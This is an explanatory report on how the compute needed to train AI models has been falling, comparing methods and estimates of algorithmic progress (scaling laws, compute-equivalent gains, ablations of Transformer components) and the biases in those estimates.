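# From cheaper AI training to general capability and economic adoption

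## What an efficiency gain is and how it can be spent

An efficiency gain in AI is a reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Better training methods and better data both produce such gains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the computation needed falls several-fold each year, though with very wide error bars. Forecasters follow this trend because it affects how capable the best models become and how many organisations can afford to build a good one. It affects the price of AI and how much people use it less directly.

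### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

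The number of operations needed to train a language model is easy to approximate. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to pass through the model and about 4 more to work out the corrections to the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

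Developers use this compute in two stages. In pre-training, the model gains its general knowledge from a very large and varied body of text, images or other material. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Post-training then refines the model. It includes further training on specialised examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Post-training used to be a small finishing step, but Bengio and colleagues report that it accounts for a growing part of recent improvement.

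Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer or carry out a task. It doesn't correct the model's parameters, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, instead of the 6 used in training. At that rate, Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens in use before inference had taken as much compute as training. Reasoning models process many more tokens per answer because they generate long chains of intermediate steps first.

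### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when compute is allocated well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. The curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small runs to predict the result of a large one.

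But the exponent is tiny, so returns diminish sharply. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and increasing it tenfold lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the formula held that far.

It cannot hold indefinitely, because no model can predict text perfectly. A later version of the law, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took as their starting point, has a floor built in:

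L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, the data term soon dominates; if they add data without enlarging the model, the size term does. The constants come from fitting curves to experiments, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

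The early history of these laws shows why that caution matters. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised this advice based on more than 400 training runs, concluding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Its test model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and did better on a large range of tasks. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of their time. An efficiency gain can therefore come from dividing the same compute budget better, without a new architecture.

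Loss is also only a proxy for what people care about. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes "performance", an objective metric such as loss, from "capabilities", the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, but a particular capability is harder to predict and may appear abruptly.

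### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 10²⁴. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 4. A developer who switches to the new method but still trains with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP can match what the old method would achieve with 1.6 × 10²⁵. The developer's effective compute is therefore 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain.

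Researchers arrive at the gain from two directions. One is to hold performance fixed and see how much less compute the new method uses, which is how Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers. The other is to hold compute fixed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, lay this out in four steps:

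1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the better result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the gain is the same at every scale, both directions give the same number, but they involve different amounts of guesswork. Running a new method on a small budget takes little compute, whereas step 3 may require an estimate for a training run that nobody has carried out, and Davidson and colleagues often had to settle for a lower bound. Some gains also grow with scale, so a single multiplier doesn't fully describe them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with C/f(C)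 compute matches the old one with C.

Effective compute is useful because it puts larger compute budgets and better methods on one scale. Hernandez and Brown observed that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while methods for training an image classifier became about 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, with good reason, since it applies an efficiency figure from image classification to systems that played games and translated text. The estimate is also meaningful only relative to a reference method, in this case the methods of 2012.

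A gain on one test may not extend to others. Davidson and colleagues examined InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and preferences. They found a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Extra pre-training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks, so a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a single benchmark is usually less useful than five times the compute.

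Distillation is hard to fit to the definition for a different reason. It means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a student that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a more than 30-fold gain. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which the student depends on. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation can spread existing capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the state of the art. It therefore contributes to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce what some model can already do, but not directly to frontier progress, the rise in the best capability that any model has reached.

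### Two ways to spend a gain

A developer with an efficiency gain of 4 can build the same model with a quarter of the compute, or keep the same compute budget and build a better model. Pilz and colleagues call the first result the access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the second the performance effect. They took this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to savings in data. A developer can also combine the two, for example by halving the budget and still doubling the effective compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 may be an example, since Bengio and colleagues think it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperforms on a range of benchmarks.

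Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a fourfold efficiency gain can either cut compute by 75% or reduce loss by 7%. Whether 7% is a lot depends on which capabilities lie just beyond the current frontier, which the scaling law doesn't predict.

Across an industry, both effects happen at once. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer. The numbers in this version of their example are invented. Suppose a capability requires 100 units of effective compute. A large developer can afford 50 units of actual compute, a mid-sized firm 10 and a university group 1. Their budgets stay constant, and all three use the same methods, which become four times as efficient at each step.

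| Cumulative gain | Large developer | Mid-sized firm | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 16 | 800 | 160 | 16 |
| 64 | 3,200 | 640 | 64 |
| 256 | 12,800 | 2,560 | 256 |

The large developer gets the capability with the first improvement, the firm with the second and the university group with the fourth. By then the large developer has 128 times what the capability requires and has presumably moved on to things the others cannot do. Access has spread even though the ratio between the budgets has not narrowed. This is the paper's main result, and it explains how "everyone is catching up" and "the leaders are still ahead" can both be true.

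Several things can upset the pattern. Where usefulness has a ceiling, the leader gains little from extra performance and the rest catch up. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvement since then has hardly mattered. Two other departures favour the leaders. Their budgets have grown, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023. The leading companies also now keep many of their methods secret, so developers don't all have the same ones. Finally, a university group can use a model without training it, by paying for access or downloading one whose developer has released the parameters, so the table shows who can build a capability but understates who can use it.

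### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run, cheaper to buy

Training compute and the price of AI involve at least three costs that can change independently, although people often treat a fall in training compute as a fall in the price of AI.

Pilz and colleagues split the cost of training into hardware price performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance those operations yield. Here, an efficiency gain means only a reduction in the operations needed for a given level of performance. The dollar cost can fall much further. For one standard of image classification, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold drop in the FLOP required, while entrants in a public competition cut the dollar cost of reaching the same standard from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other doesn't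 give the contribution of hardware. Cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips also lowered the dollar cost.

Running costs depend mainly on the size of the model and how many tokens it processes for each task. Sometimes they fall along with training costs. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so each token took about a quarter of the compute to process. At other times developers spend more on training to save on running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on far more data than the scaling law recommends. The recommended size is the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, so a model half that size needs more than twice the data to match it. The smaller model costs more to train, but each token takes half as much compute to process.

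Developers can also make the opposite trade, reducing training compute but making each answer more expensive. In one method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the model produces 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. The extra training used about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, and the compute-equivalent gain was above 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much to produce. That could be unaffordable for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

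Sellers set the price users pay. Running costs put a rough floor under that price in the long run, but competition and the need to recover past spending also affect it. Training is a one-off expense, and a cheaper way to train the next model does not reduce the cost of running the one already on sale.

### The order of the questions

Forecasting how cheaper training will affect economic adoption requires answering several questions in order, because each answer informs the next. The first is how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance has been falling. The second is what caused the fall, since a gain from distillation, or one that appears only at large scale, will not carry over to every developer. The third is how much of the gain turns into frontier progress and how much into catch-up. The fourth is whether any rise in frontier scores reflects more general capability or only better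 performance on the tests. The remaining questions are economic: how much of a saving in training developers pass on through lower prices, how much more people use AI when prices fall, and what besides price holds firms back. A forecaster needs all of these answers to judge whether cheaper training of decision-making models, which developers train to choose actions towards a goal, would speed their adoption.

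## Measuring how fast training gets more efficient

Researchers state the speed of efficiency gains in two ways. The halving time is the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. The yearly factor is how many times smaller that compute is after a year. If the halving time is T months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). A halving time of 8 months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, while 16 months gives about 1.7 and 4 months gives 8.

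Estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year range from under 2 times to 20 times or more. They cover different kinds of models and different periods, but much of the spread comes from the choice of method.

### Fixing a score and repeating the training

The most direct method is to hold performance fixed and track the compute needed to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They took open-source versions of later designs, trained most of them from scratch, and counted how many passes through the training images each one needed to do at least as well. To calculate the compute, they multiplied the number of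 passes by the number of images and the operations per image.

EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took 2.6 times as many operations, so it needed 4.3 times less compute overall. Over the whole period, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient in the same seven years.

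This method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, because somebody ran both the old training and the new. It still involves judgement. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that sets the size of each correction to the parameters, and this alone often raised a design's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in its final accuracy. They also noticed that AlexNet was very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

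The difference between a 30-fold and a 44-fold gain hardly matters over seven years, because the first is 1.6 times a year and the second is 1.7. In a comparison over a single year, an error of the same size would change the yearly factor by almost half. The more recent data cover shorter periods, so such errors affect them more.

The choice of level can do more damage. Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise for a more accurate classifier, ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months, which is reassuringly close. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model of many classifiers to calculate the halving time at a range of levels, this time counting only a classifier's first guess:

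| Accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

An old method can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so the new method looks only somewhat better. But the old method may barely be able to reach a target near the limit of current systems with any amount of compute, so the ratio of old to new compute becomes very large. A forecaster can spot this error by moving the target slightly. If the measured rate of efficiency improvement changes a lot, it mostly reflects the choice of target.

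The method also leaves out the progress needed to reach a capability for the first time. It measures only how efficiently later systems catch up, so it doesn't count whatever made AlexNet possible in 2012. Hernandez and Brown think their figure of 44 may therefore strongly understate progress in image classification. They give the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

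Image classification may not be typical. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold efficiency gain in machine translation over three years, a halving time of six months. They also report an eightfold gain in about a year for Go and a fivefold gain in two months for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota gains each mostly reflect a single research group improving its own system, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with progress across a whole field.

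### Fitting a scaling law that changes over time

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted a rate that did not depend on one chosen level. They fitted a single formula to a large set of ImageNet classifiers, starting from an existing collection of 124. In their formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and each of these can grow either because developers use more of it or because time has passed. For compute, the relation is:

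log effective compute = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

The yearly factor is e^(α_year/α_compute), because multiplying the compute by that amount adds α_year to the total, as one more year does. Erdil and Besiroglu's best estimates were 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, which give a factor of 2.8 a year and a halving time of about 8 months. When they refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. A sample of a hundred-odd classifiers doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

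That is close to twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet being an easy target. But Anson Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that their approach needs a lot of data, which is seldom available, and assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Ho had used the same approach for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. He and his colleagues started from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced N and D, the numbers of parameters and training tokens, with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

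N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the date of the model, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and d are the rates at which developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. If a is positive, a model published two years later has the loss of a larger model from the reference date. Effective parameters double every ln 2/a years and effective data every ln 2/d years. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up, so that

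1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C, T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective compute, parameters and data. If parameters and data each doubled in effectiveness every 16 months, for instance, effective compute would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and from 25 tests of their own. The formula requires a date, a parameter count, a dataset size and a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. About 231 models had all four. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6.

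The paper's preprint gives an interval of 5 to 14 months at 95% confidence, while Ho and colleagues' conference version gives 2 to 22 months at 90%. Lowering the confidence level should narrow an interval, but Epoch AI explains that the later one comes from updated data (though Epoch's own table labels it 95%). The central estimate stayed at about 8 months. As yearly factors, the preprint's interval is 1.8 to 5.3 and the conference version's is 1.5 to 64, so the revision barely changed the lower bound but raised the upper bound so much that it is nearly useless.

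A single rate for 2012 to 2023 also doesn't show whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues checked for a change in pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was usually a little faster after the cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they had too few models to detect small changes. Anyone who uses the 8-month figure as the current speed is assuming that the average over the decade still holds.

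### How much of the progress came from scale

The fitted formula also lets researchers divide the improvement in models between better methods and more compute, but the split depends on which one they change first. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model gets 40% of questions wrong. Better methods alone would reduce this to 30%, more compute alone to 24%, and both together to 20%. If methods change first, each factor accounts for 10 points of the reduction. If compute changes first, it accounts for 16 points and methods for only 4. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over all the possible orders, which here is 7 points for methods and 13 for compute.

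By this measure, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to better methods and data. The share for methods was smaller in later comparisons. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, scale accounted for about 93% of the improvement. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute a larger share, 25 to 70%, to methods.

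A cruder calculation also suggests that growth in compute contributed more than better methods. At Ho and colleagues' rate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Over the same period, the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold, doubling roughly every 6 months. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed a little under 60% of the combined growth.

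### Drawing a line at several capability levels

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor measure of systems trained to write software or solve mathematics problems. Researchers rely on benchmarks for newer models, but most benchmarks become too easy for the leading models within a year or two. Two studies from late 2025 dealt with this by placing models on a wider scale of capability and tracking how the compute needed to reach several points on it fell over time.

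One estimate came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and fitted a line through those that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. He found that the compute needed fell by roughly 16 to 60 times a year, including gains from post-training. Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned whether a few unusual models were driving the result. Scher replied by pointing to three capability levels without those models, where the compute needed still fell by about 16 to 26 times a year. One critic found these figures reasonable, or slightly high, as a measure of benchmark scores but still thought they overstated catch-up progress. Scher's overall guess is 20 times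 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The other study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), put 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues divided the scale into overlapping bands and found the first model to enter each band. They then looked for later models in the same band that had used less compute than any before them. Where at least three models qualified, they fitted a line.

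Across ten capability bands, the estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Estimates for neighbouring bands often differed widely. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 on the capability scale gave 300 times a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which overlaps two-thirds of it, gave 10. Real progress cannot differ that much between such similar levels of capability, so the difference must come from which few models fell in each band.

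Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore put more trust in a fitted formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained in different sizes with the same recipe, so that differences within a family come from compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and each with four models. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Training efficiency therefore improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

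The weak point of this estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with extra compute. If k is small, matching an improvement in methods takes a lot of compute, so the efficiency gain looks large. The estimated gain is 5-fold a year using k from the first Llama family, 4-fold using Llama 2, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Including the uncertainty in all three families, the estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

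They also ran the analysis without model families. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7 times a year, and fitting compute and release date together gave 20. The same dataset therefore yields 2.7, 6 or 20 times a year, depending on how the researchers separate compute from methods. Including distilled models made little difference, lowering the main result from 6 to about 5.

### The estimates side by side

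Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, in which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fit a statistical model and get a factor of 3 per year. In the table below, yearly factors converted from halving times are rounded.

| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 | None |
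| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 9 months | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Language pre-training, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 conference version | The same | 8 months | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 7.6 months | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, model families | Benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 4.6 months | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
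| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct lines | The same | 3.6 months | 10 | 2 to 400 (across bands) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression on date | The same | 2.8 months | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | Benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 2.8 months | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |

Most of the newer estimates are higher. Progress may have sped up, but we can't tell from the table, because the newer studies also measure something different. They use benchmark scores instead of text prediction and include some of the gains from post-training.

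### Where the estimates go wrong

#### Too few models

All the estimates since 2022 rely on models that developers had already trained for other purposes. Developers have not disclosed the training compute for most of the recent models, so a trend may rest on three or four data points. Ho, Denain and colleagues give an example of how misleading such a trend can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

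The pair shows a difference in efficiency between two companies at the same moment. Dividing that difference by a very short time produces an enormous rate. The same thing happens on a smaller scale, and usually less obviously, whenever a line starts with an inefficient model and ends soon afterwards with an efficient one. A simple check is to drop the first or last model and redraw the line.

#### Laboratories that are not equally good

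The 2024 formula for language models treats all laboratories' methods as equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result, because laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

For example, suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and that methods become ten times more efficient each year, which also adds 10 points. In one year, an ordinary laboratory trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A better laboratory, whose methods are already ten times as efficient, trains one with 10²⁵ FLOP that scores 20 points higher. A researcher who assumes the two laboratories' methods are equally efficient will conclude that ten times the compute is worth 20 points. When scores at fixed compute then rise by 10 points over the next year, the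 researcher will count that as half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and so estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of 3.2 instead of the true factor of 10.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the better laboratory's methods are 3.2 times as efficient, but it trains with only 10²³ FLOP. It loses 10 points for the smaller budget and gains 5 for the methods, so it ends up 5 points behind. Ten times the compute then appears to be worth only 5 points, so the same yearly improvement looks like a 100-fold gain in efficiency.

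The usual estimates are too low if laboratories with better methods use more compute, and too high if they use less. There are good economic reasons to expect some correlation, but it could be positive or negative. A better method makes each unit of compute more valuable, which gives a laboratory a reason to buy more, but laboratories that are short of chips have the strongest reason to work on efficiency.

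The possible error is large. One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate acknowledged in an Epoch AI post that growth could be as much as 9 times slower than estimated. Stretching the halving time from 8 months to 72 would reduce the yearly factor from 2.8 to 1.12. This is an extreme case, and no one has shown that it is correct. Estimating k within a family of models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem, but the result then depends on twelve Llama models.

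#### Missing post-training

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate deliberately excludes post-training, so it misses the gains from teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics benchmarks. At a rate of 2.8 times a year, a one-off gain of that size would take more than two years.

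The more recent estimates use scores that reflect some of these gains but often lack figures for the compute that produced them, which biases the estimates upwards. Suppose an older model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new one matches it with 2 × 10²⁴ of pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁴ of post-training that its developer never disclosed. The gain would appear to be fourfold when it is actually twofold. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so part of their higher scores comes from inference compute, which even a complete count of training compute would not include.

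#### Models tuned to the tests

If developers tune newer models to the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals watch, scores rise faster than general ability, and estimates of efficiency gains come out too high. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models did better on the publicised benchmarks by 0.12 units of capability, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

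That is only mildly comforting. The comparison used about ten benchmarks of each kind, so it could easily miss a real effect. With the average k of 0.168, an advantage of 0.12 units has the same effect as doubling compute. If only the newer of two models a year apart had that advantage, the measured yearly factor would be double the true one.

### Choosing a rate

The February 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's own view. The author's best guess is that training gets 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. The author adds that the numbers might be different on another day.

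The main argument that training efficiency improves by at least a factor of several each year is that different methods keep giving similar results. The post also notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the same training compute. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models suggests a gain of a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months alongside a guess of about a factor of 4 a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about a factor of 3 a year from Gundlach and colleagues.

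The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's figure is an informed guess. Gundlach and colleagues based theirs on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and those prices depend more on the cost of running a model than on the cost of training it. The statistical estimates are all affected by undisclosed compute and differences between laboratories, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. A rate above 2 seems likely, but the evidence for 10 rather than 4 is much weaker because it depends on post-training gains, which researchers measure least well.

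The difference grows quickly over time. After three years, a result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ if the requirement fell 2-fold a year, 10²² if it fell 10-fold, and less than 10²⁰ if it fell 50-fold, which is a total reduction of 125,000-fold. Ho and colleagues never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data for 2012 to 2023, although their estimated rate implied a 22,000-fold gain. They caution that their results are not good evidence that modern methods would let a very small training run match a very large one.

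## Finding out where a measured gain came from

A forecaster can't tell from a yearly rate of efficiency improvement who benefits from it or how long it will last. Methods that work on any budget help a small laboratory as much as a large one, and if developers keep finding them, progress can continue even if training budgets stop growing. If the gain appears only in very large training runs, small laboratories miss most of it, and it stops growing when the runs stop getting larger. A developer can use distillation only if somebody has already trained a larger model to learn from.

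There is good reason to doubt that new methods explain all the measured progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The post offers two explanations. Some methods may help more as training compute grows, and much of the improvement may have come from better data.

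### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the 2026 revision of their paper. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They ran these tests on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, and it lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it.

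| Modern component | What it does | Older or simpler version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Post-RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Turns measured errors into corrections | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the signal within each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
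| Cosine schedule | Changes the size of the corrections during training | Other schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together gives less than 6, and even that is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

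They explain this by saying that the parts of a model suit one another. An old part may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, so swapping a single part exaggerates how much that part has improved. But the size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

Some innovations are hard to test on such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used factors of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a 76-fold gain, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

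### Why the gain grows with compute

An LSTM, short for long short-term memory network, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated floor, the E of the earlier scaling law. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The modern and retro Transformers therefore improve at almost the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind.

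The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's when both reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that this ratio is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. At a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the gain is 7.9. At a lower loss, which by the formula takes the Transformer about 30 times as much compute, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is 29. The gain more than triples although neither design changes.

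The correction from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's also becomes more valuable with scale, because the two rules diverge further as the compute budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues' results imply that parameters should grow in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is training compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla researchers arrived at equal growth by using larger models and a more careful training setup. For the compute that trained Chinchilla, Kaplan's rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's developers chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

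Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the correction saves, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law holds. The formula gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 14-fold at 6 × 10²³, the compute used to train Chinchilla. But developers had not followed Kaplan's rule that closely. Compared with Gopher, which a leading laboratory had trained, Chinchilla's gain under the same scaling law is only about fourfold, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues calculated.

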